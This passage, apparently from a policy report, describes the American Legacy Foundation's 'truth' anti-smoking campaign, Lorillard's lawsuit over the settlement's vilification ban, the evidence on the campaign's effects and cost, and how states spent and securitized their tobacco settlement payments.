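The foundation's campaign drew objections as soon as it began, in February 2000. The foundation pulled two of its first four television advertisements after Philip Morris complained, according to California Healthline's *BIG TOBACCO*. In "Body Bags", teenagers stack 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's building, one for each person that tobacco kills in a day. In "Lie Detector", they try to deliver a lie detector to the company's marketing department. News 9's *Anti-smoking commercials pulled following complaints* reported that the television network CBS and some state attorneys general had also objected, and that the foundation planned to rework both advertisements.

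Television networks were also an obstacle. Melillo (2000) reported in the trade magazine Adweek that CBS had refused to air either spot, or a third called "Shredder", in its existing form. Fox had turned down "Body Bags". The foundation probably broadcast reworked versions, since it later defended all three advertisements in court.

Some activists thought the foundation had given in too easily to Philip Morris. *American Legacy Foundation Caves to Philip Morris* called the company's threats standard practice and said that California's health director had refused to give in to similar threats, after which the industry and the television stations backed down. But Section VI(h) did not apply to California's campaign. Healton testified that the restrictions applied only to the foundation.

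### From a radio spot to two lawsuits

The lawsuit grew out of a 2001 radio advertisement, "Dog Walker". An actor telephoned Lorillard and offered to sell the company dog urine, which he said was full of urea, a chemical that cigarette makers use. The two employees who took the call did not know that he was an actor or that he was recording them.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, which later heard a related insurance case, Lorillard threatened legal action and a complaint to the federal broadcasting regulator in July 2001. In November it sent a draft complaint alleging slander, libel and unfair practices. It offered to settle, without asking for money, if the foundation retracted the spot, acknowledged as false any suggestion that Lorillard added urea or a derivative of dog urine to its cigarettes, and stopped recording Lorillard's employees.

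On January 18, 2002, Lorillard changed its approach and gave notice that it would sue under the settlement, which required signatories to wait 30 days before filing. The foundation had not signed the settlement, so it did not have to wait. A Lorillard spokesman had suggested that the company might sue in 46 states, so the foundation filed first. On February 13, it asked a Delaware court to declare that it had done nothing wrong. Lorillard sued in North Carolina six days later, but that case was put on hold while the Delaware case proceeded.

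The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in January 2003 that Lorillard could sue the foundation under the settlement. In August 2005 it held that none of the advertisements broke the rules. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld both rulings on July 17, 2006.

### What the courts thought the words meant

The two sides had picked 20 advertisements for the court to judge, ten each. On appeal Lorillard concentrated on "Dog Walker", "Lie Detector" and two others:

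- In "Shredder", two young people with megaphones stand outside a tobacco company and offer it a giant shredder for its "embarrassing" reports. One report says that "today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer". They feed it into the machine, followed by a filing cabinet, a briefcase and a computer.
- In "Hypnosis", young people drive through a wealthy suburb looking for tobacco executives. Loudspeakers on their van play a soothing voice that says "I am a good person" and "Tomorrow I will look for a new job."

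The limit to three subjects mattered little in the case. Vice Chancellor Lamb, who decided the case in the Court of Chancery, counted marketing to children as a social cost of tobacco, and Lorillard barely argued the point. The dispute was about the two undefined terms.

| | "Vilification" | "Personal attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Lorillard | Words that disparage the companies or lower their standing | Negative criticism or portrayal of the companies' or employees' character or conduct |
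| The foundation | An abusive statement that is false or unfair | A bitter or hostile assault on an identified person, concerning their private life |
| Court of Chancery | Something stronger and more contemptuous than disparagement | More than criticism, aimed at the private characteristics of a specific person or company |
| Delaware Supreme Court | A denunciation that is both unfounded and abusive or slanderous | A verbal assault that is offensive, belligerent and fiercely or severely critical |

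Lorillard's definitions would have left the foundation with very little to say. Lamb pointed out that the health warnings on Lorillard's own packs disparage the company, at least by implication, and asked whether an advertisement containing only those warnings would count as vilification.

He could not ask what the negotiators had intended, because the settlement barred their discussions as evidence. He also gave up on dictionaries, since both sides had quoted the same definition to support opposite conclusions. He looked instead at how judges and legal scholars had used the words, going back to a Delaware blasphemy case of 1837. They mostly used "vilification" for things like racial slurs and accusations of sexual abuse.

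The Delaware Supreme Court disapproved of this method. It said that a court should look up an ordinary word in a dictionary because a reasonable person signing a contract would do so. But it treated any mistake as harmless because the dictionary definitions, including those Lorillard had cited, also supported the foundation's position.

The courts also disagreed about who the advertisements were aimed at. Lamb had found that phrases such as "Big Tobacco" were too vague to make an attack personal. The Supreme Court held that the word "collectively" covered unnamed companies as a group, so the advertisements did have targets. They still did not violate the ban, because the young people in them sound friendly and offer to help, and because Lorillard did not dispute that the reports in "Shredder" existed or that tobacco companies had contradicted themselves about nicotine.

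This victory may not protect every accurate advertisement. Under the Supreme Court's definitions, vilification has to be unfounded, so an accurate advertisement cannot be vilification. But a personal attack does not have to be false, so a true accusation made in a furious tone might still break the rule.

The foundation was also lucky with "Dog Walker", the only one of the 20 ads to name a company. Lamb wrote that he would most likely have found it a personal attack if Lorillard had objected to the use of its name, but Lorillard's lawyer said at the hearing that the name was not the problem.

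Neither court decided whether the ban covered advertisements paid for from the base payments. The foundation said it had funded six of the 20 this way, including "Shredder", "Hypnosis" and "Lie Detector". Lamb thought the wording might technically exempt these six, but he warned that relying on this defense might breach the duty of good faith, because under the settlement the education fund was meant to pay for advertising and the base payments for administration.

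### The emails

The foundation broke the rule with a tool on its website. Visitors filled in the blanks of a form letter and sent it to a tobacco executive chosen from a list. One letter accused the recipient's company of knowing that cigarettes caused cancer and trying to cover it up. It ended by asking the Lord to have mercy on the executive's "pathetic" something, with the visitor supplying the last word. The site warned against profanity, but many visitors used it.

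Lamb found that these emails were personal attacks even before anyone filled in the blanks. They went to named people and condemned them for their work. He also held the foundation responsible for what visitors added, because the form was almost impossible to complete politely.

Lorillard got no remedy, however. It had blocked the emails with a filter that cost less than $1,000, and the foundation had removed the tool, so Lamb called the breach too minor to justify damages or an order. The Supreme Court upheld that decision. Lorillard had failed to pursue its claim for the cost of the filter, and none of the employees who received the emails had joined the case.

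The emails are the best argument for some limit of this kind. A company that must pay for its critics' advertising can reasonably ask that the money not be used to abuse its staff. But a rule against harassing individuals would have dealt with the emails without putting "Shredder" at risk.

### Why Lorillard could sue

The foundation argued that Lorillard had no right to sue because the foundation had never signed the settlement. The states had created the foundation, and its bylaws repeated the ban, so it argued that only the states should be able to enforce the ban.

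The courts rejected this argument using a rule of company law. The founders of a corporation often have to make contracts for it before it exists, such as a lease on its first office. Once formed, the corporation is bound by any of these contracts that it adopts, either expressly or by accepting the benefits while knowing the terms. The courts treated the attorneys general as the founders and the settlement as the contract. The foundation had taken the companies' money, and its bylaws recognized the settlement as binding and prohibited any amendment that would conflict with it. The Supreme Court added that the foundation's nonprofit status made no difference.

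*Supreme Court Affirms Contract Interpretation and Application of Preincorporation Agreement Doctrine* (2006), a post on a Delaware litigation blog, singled out this holding as important, and it may matter more to anyone designing a levy than the ruling on the advertisements. The companies had no say in running the foundation, but they could still sue it over the content of its work. The terms bound the foundation even though it had never agreed to them, because it had accepted the money.

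The ban on vilification would have mattered less if only the states could sue to enforce it. Some attorneys general had objected to the first advertisements, but 34 states later filed briefs in the Chancery case, probably on the foundation's side. After the final ruling, one attorney general praised the campaign's "harsh honesty" in The Newtown Bee's *Attorney General Backing Truth in Tobacco Ads* and said Lorillard had taken "our attack" personally. Officials with that view would have been unlikely to sue over "Dog Walker". The negotiators could have let only the states enforce Section VI(h) against the foundation, though the companies might have refused to sign.

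### The cost of winning

In its North Carolina suit, Lorillard asked for $2 in damages and court orders to make the foundation comply. The foundation spent about $17 million defending itself, roughly two-thirds of a year's base payments.

The foundation could not recover its costs from Lorillard's lawsuit from its insurers. A federal appeals court upheld a ruling that none of its policies covered them (*American Legacy Foundation v. National Union Fire Insurance Company*, Weis 2010). One policy excluded claims for breach of contract, and the lower court held that this exclusion applied because it agreed with the Delaware ruling that the settlement bound the foundation. The reasoning that let Lorillard sue therefore also helped the insurer avoid paying. The foundation had also weakened its case by failing to get the insurer's written consent before incurring the costs.

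The foundation said in a statement quoted by Adweek that the dispute had "threatened to close the foundation's doors". The danger was real because one of Lorillard's counterclaims asked the court to declare the foundation ineligible to run the education fund, which had been its main source of income, or to receive money from it. Damages of $2 would not have closed the foundation, and a court might well have chosen a milder remedy than ineligibility, such as ordering the foundation to stop running particular advertisements.

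*Tobacco industry litigation strategies to oppose tobacco control media campaigns* (Ibrahim and Glantz, 2006) places the case within a wider pattern. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard had also sued to stop California's advertisements, partly on free-speech grounds, and lost that case too. Ibrahim and Glantz concluded that such lawsuits still burden campaigns financially and make them less productive.

### Did the ban chill the foundation's speech?

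The foundation censored its own advertisements long before any court ordered it to. It hired the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering to review drafts and estimate the chance that each would violate the settlement. The lawyers considered the tone, the amount of criticism, whether the draft accused anyone of greed or lying, and whether it singled out a person or company. A "low" rating meant a one-in-ten chance of a violation, and a "high" rating meant one in three. Drafts with higher ratings also needed approval from the board or, later, from a special committee if the risk was moderate.

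According to the opinion on FindLaw, the foundation abandoned four advertisements that the lawyers had rated high-risk: "Conscience Patch", "Tobacco Company", "Uncle Ray Ray" and one version of "Interview". It also changed a line saying that the tobacco industry kills a third of its customers to say that tobacco products kill them. The lawyers rated a draft of "Shredder" high-risk partly because it called the reports "incriminating", and the foundation changed the word to "embarrassing".

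That edit may have helped in court. In explaining why "Shredder" was acceptable, the Supreme Court noted that the young people "merely call the reports 'embarrassing'". The foundation won with the version its lawyers had already softened, so the ruling does not show that the original would have survived.

Some of this caution was useful. Healton testified that the risk of a lawsuit was one reason the foundation was more careful than Florida had been to substantiate its facts. But Lorillard produced evidence of a memo in which she had written that truth was no defense to vilification.

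The ban changed what the foundation said but did not stop its campaign from attacking the industry. Four abandoned drafts and a few altered words are a small loss compared with the 20 confrontational advertisements in the case, though there is no record of the ideas that writers never proposed because they knew the lawyers would object. The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020) counts restrictions negotiated in settlements among the industry's tactics, along with lobbying, diverting funds and lawsuits. It reports that such efforts helped eliminate the state campaigns in Minnesota and Florida but only impeded the foundation's.

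The ruling clarified the rule, but it came more than three years after the last scheduled payment to the education fund. During the years when the foundation had the most to spend on advertising, it could rely only on its lawyers' estimates of what the rule allowed.

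## What the foundation's campaign achieved, compared with the industry's own

Between 2000 and 2002, American teenagers saw two national campaigns against youth smoking. The foundation ran "truth", which criticized the cigarette companies' conduct as far as the settlement allowed. Philip Morris ran "Think. Don't Smoke", which began in 1998 and featured wholesome teenagers explaining why they did not smoke. Cigarette money paid for both, but Philip Morris controlled only its own campaign. Youth smoking fell quickly in those years, and several research teams tried to estimate how much each campaign had contributed.

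### Comparing places that saw more and fewer ads

The best-known estimate comes from Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between "truth" antismoking ads and youth smoking*. They used Monitoring the Future, a federal survey of about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12 each spring. The share who had smoked in the past month fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the researchers credited the campaign with about 22% of that decline.

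Because the campaign was national, the researchers had no group of teenagers who had missed it entirely. Instead they compared television markets, since the campaign reached some much more than others. Advertisers measure exposure in gross rating points, the percentage of the target audience that an ad reaches multiplied by the average number of times it reaches them. A hundred points equal an average of one viewing per person. The researchers added up the points in each of 210 markets from the campaign's launch to the date of the survey and tested whether students smoked less where the total was higher. This is called a dose-response design, because a treatment that works should usually do more at a higher dose.

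CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates prevention programs, gives the calculation behind the 22%. The model predicted that without the campaign, smoking would have fallen only to 19.6%, which is 1.6 percentage points above the actual rate. That difference is 22% of the total fall of 7.3 points, and the researchers estimated that it meant roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The effect was small in spring 2000, a few months after the launch, and clear by 2001, as expected if the ads took time to work.

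By the same estimate, 78% of the fall had other causes. Smoking was already declining by 3.2% a year before the launch, and by 6.8% a year afterward. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group that welcomed the study, listed higher prices, smoke-free public places, marketing restrictions and state programs among the other likely contributors.

The study's design accounts fairly well for prices. The price increases that followed the settlement were nationwide, so they cannot easily explain why students smoked less in markets with more advertising. Prices and spending on tobacco control also varied between states, and the researchers adjusted for both.

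It handles local differences less well when they happen to match the ads' reach, such as the school programs and local laws against selling tobacco to minors that CrimeSolutions mentions. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009), which shares three of the study's five authors, describes another problem. Cities tend to have fewer smokers than rural areas and also received more "truth" advertising, so the ads could appear to work even if they did nothing. The 2005 study adjusted for each market's income, education and population, which should remove some of this bias but perhaps not all. It also counted every student surveyed from 1997 to 1999 as unexposed, so part of the comparison is between the years before and after the launch.

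### Following the same people

A second study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009), avoided some of these problems. It used a different survey, which had interviewed the same 8,904 adolescents every year from 1997 to 2004, and adjusted for how rural each market was, as well as for prices, state spending and family background. Every 10,000 rating points, or about 100 viewings per person, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. At age 20, for example, 6.8% of those who had never smoked started, compared with an estimated 8.5% without the campaign.

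The researchers concluded that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people from trying smoking by the end of 2004. The survey asked about a person's first cigarette, and many people who try one never become regular smokers, so fewer than 450,000 of them would have gone on to smoke regularly.

An experiment would have given the most convincing evidence, and researchers attempted one. Davis and colleagues report that it covered seven communities, some chosen at random to receive extra "truth" advertising. In two of them, the researchers raised the volume of ads to between 100% and 120% of the national average. Teenagers there were only slightly more likely to know of the campaign, and attitudes and smoking did not differ significantly between communities.

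This is only weak evidence against the campaign, because seven communities are too few to detect a modest effect, and ads that teenagers barely noticed could hardly have changed their behavior. But it means that no randomized test supports the case for the campaign.

Davis and colleagues then used the same survey to compare individuals. Among those who did not smoke at the start, teenagers who later recalled frequently seeing "truth" ads had 25% lower odds of having become smokers than those who recalled seeing them rarely or never. Memory is a poor measure of exposure because a teenager who already dislikes smoking may pay more attention to ads against it. The researchers adjusted for earlier smoking intentions and awareness of the campaign, but had not asked at the start how often people had seen the ads. Only 47% of the 34,740 students completed all three rounds, and smokers were more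 likely to drop out. The researchers tried to correct for this by weighting the answers.

### What the campaign cost and saved

Holtgrave and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the campaign had saved far more in medical costs than the foundation spent on it. The Community Guide's *Reducing Tobacco Use and Secondhand Smoke Exposure*, a review of economic studies, sets out their main calculation:

- The foundation spent just over $324 million from 2000 to 2002 to develop, broadcast, evaluate and litigate the campaign.
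- The researchers took the 2005 estimate of 300,000 fewer young smokers and, to be cautious, reduced it to 169,800.
- They assumed that each of these people would save $13,072 in lifetime medical costs, which comes to about $2.2 billion.
- After subtracting the cost of the campaign, they arrived at a saving of $1.9 billion.

A more optimistic estimate, which used all 300,000 people and a higher medical cost, was $5.4 billion in savings. The pessimistic estimate included the cost of treating nonsmokers in the extra years they live. By that estimate, the campaign cost $4,302 for each year of healthy life it added, which is still cheap for a health program.

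These figures depend on the 2005 estimate and share its weaknesses, but the main calculation leaves a lot of room for error. At a saving of $13,072 per person, the campaign would have paid for itself by preventing about 24,800 people from becoming smokers, roughly a seventh of the number that Holtgrave and colleagues assumed.

The 2009 study of first cigarettes gave a lower cost of $544 for each person the campaign kept from starting to smoke, according to *truth campaign prevented almost half a million teens from smoking*, from RTI International, the research institute where Farrelly worked. That figure is the $245 million spent on television advertising divided by 450,000 people, so it leaves out the cost of lawyers, evaluators and making the ads.

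*Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* estimates an even higher return for FinishIt, a later "truth" campaign, at $174 for every dollar spent. About $144 of that is money saved by people who would otherwise have smoked, $24 is money saved by their families, and $7 is money saved by everyone else. That $7 is still a good return, and it is the more useful figure for deciding whether the public gains from a levy.

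### Who did the evaluations

The foundation was closely involved in much of this research. Two of the 2005 study's five authors were its president, Cheryl Healton, and its former chief operating officer, M. Lyndon Haviland. RTI was the foundation's official evaluation center, and staff from both organizations worked together to assess the programs the foundation funded. The paper by Davis and colleagues also had an author employed by the foundation.

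The same few people produced most of the evidence in the campaign's favor, though there were some safeguards. The 2005 study used a survey that the foundation did not run. RTI researchers alone wrote the 2009 study of first cigarettes, with a grant from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal agency. Michael Siegel, who later criticized the foundation's spending, reviewed a draft of an early evaluation. A published article with an author from the foundation reported the failed experiment.

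Work by others partly supports them. A study of more than 51,000 students in the 75 largest television markets found that those who saw more state antismoking ads were less likely to smoke, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Study Shows State Anti-Tobacco…*. The study adjusted for prices and smoking restrictions, but it tested state campaigns rather than the foundation's.

Florida closed the campaign that the foundation had used as a model for its own. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that youth smoking in the state was still falling in 2004 but had risen by 2006 among those aged 16 and over. The timing is consistent with the ads having worked, but other causes are hard to rule out because there were only two surveys after the closure and no comparison state.

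The least favorable result comes from university researchers. In *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021) found no link between how much "truth" and state advertising had reached 12th graders' markets and whether those students had started smoking one or two years later.

Colston and colleagues suggested that the ads may work only in the short term. Their study does not refute the earlier ones, since it combined two kinds of campaign and most of the people it looked at were past the target age of 12 to 17. They also noted that most earlier studies of high school students had found an effect. But if some teenagers just started smoking later, the campaign permanently prevented fewer people from smoking than the 2005 estimate suggests.

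### The foundation's anti-vaping ads

The foundation has since turned much of its advertising against vaping, and the evidence that these ads work is weaker. Skran (2026), in *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns*, reports that vaping among high school students fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024, but the FDA was running its own campaign for most of that period. News of serious lung injuries among people who vaped also broke in 2019, and Wang, Gamst and colleagues (2026), in *EVALI, anti-vaping advertising, quit attempts, and susceptibility*, treat it as another possible cause of the decline.

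The fall is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the foundation's ads in particular. Skran describes a pooled analysis of 12 US studies, in which anti-vaping messages made young people more likely to think vaping was risky but had less effect on whether they intended to vape. Some critics argue that "truth" and the FDA's campaign promote vaping by accident, because they copy the bright colors and fruit flavors of the ads they are meant to counter. The foundation aims its ads at people aged 15 to 24, and 18% of college students still vaped in 2023. These students may be ignoring the ads or may have become addicted in high school.

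### Philip Morris's campaign

The foundation's surveys compared "truth" with Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" from the start. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002) reports that in late 2000, 75% of 12- to 17-year-olds could describe at least one "truth" ad and 66% could describe at least one of Philip Morris's. "Truth" appealed about equally to teenagers who smoked, those who were open to smoking and those who had ruled it out. Philip Morris's ads appealed least to the first two groups, which a prevention campaign most needs to reach.

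The Communication Initiative's *Getting to the Truth*, which summarizes a journal article by the same research team, reports that teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris ads were less likely to believe that cigarette companies lie about the health risks and more likely to intend to smoke. The foundation's "truth" campaign shifted the beliefs it targeted by 6.6% to 26.4%, but improved intentions about smoking only slightly.

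Judging Philip Morris's ads by whether teenagers distrusted the industry was a little unfair, since the ads did not try to teach that. Intentions and smoking are fairer tests. Davis and colleagues later measured both for the two campaigns, comparing teenagers who recalled each one often with those who recalled it rarely or never:

| | "truth" | "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Share who recalled it often | 30.8% | 6.6% |
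| Odds of coming to intend to smoke soon | 52% lower | 76% higher |
| Odds of becoming a current smoker | 25% lower | No significant difference |

Philip Morris's ads did have some good effects in this survey. Teenagers at low risk of smoking who often recalled them were more likely to disapprove of smoking. The ads had almost no effect on the beliefs of those at high risk.

Research from outside the foundation found weaker evidence of harm from the companies' ads for teenagers, but more worrying results for their ads urging parents to talk to their children. Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company*, matched ratings data from 75 markets with surveys of 103,172 students. Tobacco companies' ads for teenagers had little relation to smoking in either direction. Among students in grades 10 and 12, however, each extra viewing of an ad for parents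 was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. This seems a large effect for a single viewing, so the figure needs some caution. The safest reading is that the companies' ads for teenagers did no measurable good, while the evidence that they did harm is mixed.

The director of Philip Morris's youth programs testified that they aimed to delay smoking until age 18, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*, so the company does not seem to have been trying to stop people from ever smoking. *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) found in the company's internal papers that worries about regulation had driven its interest in youth smoking prevention. The tobacco companies never checked whether their campaigns reduced youth smoking, and instead counted media mentions and tracked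 their own image, according to *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents*.

The two campaigns differed in message as well as in who controlled the money, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of the message. But control largely explains why the messages differed. Philip Morris was unlikely to pay for ads about its own marketing, and its campaign left out addiction and the long-term damage to health. The foundation could use the approach that experts recommended and then measure whether fewer teenagers smoked.

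All of this evidence concerns advertising rather than laboratory science, but the companies made a very similar choice of subject in the research they funded. Philip Morris paid for ads against teenage smoking that didn't discuss what cigarettes do, and the Council for Tobacco Research had mostly paid for biology with little bearing on smoking.

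## How states spent and borrowed against the settlement money

The foundation's $1.7 billion was less than 1% of what the companies agreed to pay over the first 25 years. Nearly all the rest went to the states, which could spend it however they liked. According to *Tobacco Settlement, Securitization and Tobacco Control Board* (Onsager, Runde and Swissdorf, 2003), a briefing from Wisconsin's Legislative Fiscal Bureau, the companies owed the states $12.7 billion in five initial payments, before adjustments. They also owed annual payments that started at $4.5 billion in 2000 and reached $9 billion in 2018, plus another $861 million a year from 2008 to 2017.

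### No duty to spend it on tobacco

The settlement's only rule against diverting this money applied only to the tobacco companies. Section III(n), in the copy posted by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), bars them from supporting the use of settlement money for anything "neither tobacco-related nor health-related". A legislature could still decide to spend the money on roads, though a cigarette maker could not lobby for it.

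State legislators learned early that the settlement didn't restrict how they spent the money. At a 1999 North Dakota legislative hearing, a representative asked whether it could pay for a dike in Grand Forks, which had flooded in 1997. Heidi Heitkamp, the state's attorney general, replied that "you can use this money for whatever you want to use it for."

There was a reasonable case for this freedom. The states had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, which they had already paid from their general budgets. A plaintiff who recovers money is normally free to spend it as they choose.

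The federal government pays much of the cost of Medicaid, so it had a claim to part of the settlement money. In 1999 the states asked Congress to waive that claim. Twombly (2004), in *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost To Curb Cigarette Use*, reports that the leaders of the National Governors Association pledged at the time to spend "a significant portion" of the money on helping smokers quit, health care, education and programs for children. Congress waived the claim. The pledge was not binding, and it was so broad that a state could arguably keep it by spending the money on schools.

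### Where the money went

Congress later required its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to report each year on how the states used the payments. GAO based *Tobacco Settlement* (2003) on a survey of budget officials in the 46 states and did not check their answers. The states received $6.2 billion in fiscal 2002 and expected the same amount in 2003. They put about half of this money into health programs but only 5% into tobacco control, down from 7% in the previous two years.

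Twelve states had also raised $10.6 billion by selling some of their future payments to investors. They used 31% of that money to close budget gaps in 2002 and 66% in 2003. Tobacco control got 0.04% of it in 2002.

According to Twombly's figures from GAO's next survey, states used 36% of $12.8 billion to close budget gaps in fiscal 2003 and expected to use 54% of $11.4 billion the following year. The share for health was 24% and falling. These figures probably combine the regular payments with the money from investors.

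State prevention spending is usually measured against the amount that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends for each state. In 2003 the CDC's recommended minimums totaled $1.6 billion a year. A state's minimum was usually 20% to 25% of its settlement payments, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Report on Fifth Anniversary of 1998 Tobacco Settlement Finds Most States Fail* (2003). The states were spending about a third of the total minimum, after cutting their programs by 28% in two years. In a poll of 1,000 people that the Campaign published with its report, 76% said at least half of the settlement money should go to prevention.

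Spending has since recovered, but only to about where it was in 2002, and inflation has made that money worth much less. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* gives these amounts:

| Fiscal year | State spending on prevention and quitting, in millions |
|---|---|
| 2000 | $680.3 |
| 2002 | $749.7 |
| 2004 | $542.8 |
| 2008 | $717.2 |
| 2012 | $456.7 |
| 2020 | $739.7 |
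| 2026 | $728.6 |

The CDC's recommended spending has risen to $3.3 billion, so the 2026 figure is 22% of it. Only Maine spends the full amount recommended for it, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of theirs, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* estimates that the states would collect $21.7 billion from tobacco in fiscal 2026, about $7 billion from settlements and $14.7 billion from taxes. Prevention received 3.4% of the total. Even if all of that had come from the settlements, it would be only about a tenth of the settlement money.

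Kentucky, a tobacco-growing state, received $94.4 million from the settlement. It spends half of its settlement money on helping farms diversify and splits the rest between early childhood programs and a health care fund (lexingtonky.news, *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*). None of it goes specifically to tobacco prevention. New York takes in more than $1 billion a year from the settlement and tobacco taxes, but the American Lung Association gave its prevention funding an F (Colangelo, *Amid federal anti-tobacco cuts, NYS gets 'F' for prevention programs*, 2026).

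Most of these criticisms come from groups that campaign for more prevention spending, but GAO's figures, which came from the states, support them. The harm done by the diversion is harder to determine. Adult smoking fell from 23.3% in 2000 to 10.8% in 2023, according to the American Lung Association (2026), which credits sustained prevention work. Since the states as a group never spent what the CDC recommended, higher prices and other factors probably caused much of the decline. Smoking might have fallen faster with better-funded programs.

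Stanton Glantz, the tobacco control researcher, told Twombly that there was nothing wrong with using settlement money to cover state budget shortfalls. He thought health groups had been wrong to treat the money as an entitlement instead of arguing for prevention funding on its merits. He was right that the states owed them nothing under the settlement. But a levy gives its beneficiaries little more than they would have had without it if they have to compete for the money every year. The foundation never had this problem, because it was a separate organization with its own money under the settlement, which specified what that money was for.

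### Selling future payments

The foundation saved part of its money so that it could keep working after the payments stopped. Many states instead sold payments they had not yet received, a practice called securitization. Washington State, for example, did this in 2002, and the document that investors received, the Tobacco Settlement Authority's *Tobacco Settlement Asset-Backed Bonds, Series 2002* (2002), gives the details.

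1. The legislature created the Tobacco Settlement Authority, a public agency legally separate from the state.
2. The state sold the Authority 29.2% of its settlement payments from July 2003 onward, along with the first $30 million due before then.
3. The Authority borrowed the purchase price by issuing $517.9 million in bonds.
4. The settlement's escrow agent began sending the sold payments straight to a trustee for the bondholders, so they never passed through the state treasury.
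5. The trustee covered the Authority's running costs, paid the interest and principal due, and used anything left over to repay the bonds early.
6. Once the Authority has repaid all the bonds, the payments revert to the state.

The bonds are not state debt, so if the settlement payments are too small to repay them, the bondholders cannot make the state pay from its taxes.

The legislature had already written $450 million from the sale into its 2001–2003 budget, so the governor sold whatever share would raise that much. To give the state $450 million, the Authority had to borrow more:

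| Use of the $517.9 million | Millions |
|---|---|
| Payment to the state | $450.0 |
| Reserve in case payments fell short | $45.5 |
| Discount to investors on the bonds' face value | $10.7 |
| Cost of issuing the bonds | $5.9 |
| Interest due in the first months | $4.9 |
| Running costs | $0.8 |

The state moved the $450 million to its general fund. It planned to use the cash to refinance debt, pay for capital projects and cover day-to-day needs.

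### Cash now against income later

Investors in a sale like this discount each future payment, which means they work out how much they would need to invest today to have that amount when the payment is due. If they want a return of *r* a year, a payment due in *n* years is now worth its amount divided by (1 + *r*)ⁿ.

A state expecting $50 million a year for 16 years would receive $800 million in all. If it sold those payments to investors who wanted 6.7% a year, close to what investors earned on Washington's longer bonds, it would get at most about $482 million now, before fees and reserves. The first payment, due in a year, would be worth $46.9 million today, the tenth $26.1 million, and the last $17.7 million.

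Washington's figures were similar. The state got $450 million for settlement payments that, under the Authority's main forecast, would total about $840 million by mid-2018. The Authority would then have only $15 million of debt left.

Most of this gap is interest, which any borrower pays, so it does not prove that the sale was a bad deal. A state can usually borrow more cheaply by pledging its taxes, but then it has to repay the loan even if smokers quit. The stronger objection is that Washington gave up 16 years or more of income largely to balance one two-year budget, which left later legislatures with less to spend, including on prevention.

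### When sales fell faster than forecast

The states' payments, like the foundation's, shrink as cigarette sales fall. Onsager and colleagues explain that the auditor compares the original companies' national shipments with those of 1997 and reduces the payment by 98% of the percentage decline. By the 2002 annual payment, shipments had fallen 19.2%, so the auditor cut the payment by 18.8%. The inflation adjustment adds at least 3% a year to the annual payments, so they still grow if sales fall slowly.

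Washington's bonds depended on cigarette sales falling slowly. The Authority's forecasting firm expected consumption to fall by an average of 1.72% a year through 2032, but the original companies' shipments have fallen by nearly 5% a year since 1999. The forecast implied that they would ship about 259 billion cigarettes in 2025, more than twice the actual number. Some of the missing sales went to rival companies, but most of the shortfall came from people smoking less than forecast.

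The states are also receiving less than was forecast. The 2002 forecast was that the original companies would pay the 46 states $9.9 billion in 2026. The estimate for fiscal 2026 is $7 billion, even though it covers all the settlements, including those of the four states that settled separately.

Washington fell well behind schedule in repaying its bonds. About $178 million was still outstanding in June 2018, compared with $15 million in the main forecast, according to the Tobacco Settlement Authority's *Tobacco Settlement Revenue Refunding Bonds, Series 2018* (2018). In 2002 the Authority had projected a balance of about $187 million if consumption fell 3.5% a year. The actual balance was close to that, but the comparison is rough because the Authority refinanced the bonds in 2013.

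A tobacco bond can fall behind its forecast like this for many years without defaulting. Under the terms of the 2002 bonds, the Authority would default if it missed an interest payment or failed to repay a bond by its final due date, which was 2032 for the last of them. The early repayments in the forecast were expected but not required. When sales disappointed, the state was therefore affected first, because it had to wait longer to get its payments back. Investors would lose money only if sales fell much further.

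Some states and counties took on more risk by issuing capital appreciation bonds. An ordinary bond pays interest about every six months, but a capital appreciation bond pays nothing until it matures. The unpaid interest is added to the debt and earns interest itself. At 7% a year, a government that raises $10 million this way will owe about $150 million after 40 years. These bonds let governments raise more cash from payments they had already pledged, but repayment depends on cigarette sales decades ahead.

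As sales fell faster than forecast, rating agencies downgraded many tobacco bonds to "junk", meaning they saw a substantial risk of default. Some issuers, including Washington, have refinanced on better terms. Many capital appreciation bonds do not mature until the 2040s or later, so investors may not know for a long time how much they will lose. Until then, surplus payments that would have returned to the states may go to bondholders instead.

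### Do states have a stake in smoking?

Investors in tobacco bonds gain when more people smoke. The Tobacco Settlement Authority warned investors in 2018 that the settlement payments could fall because of cigarette taxes, smoke-free laws, a higher minimum age for buying cigarettes and products that help people quit, most of which a state health department would want.

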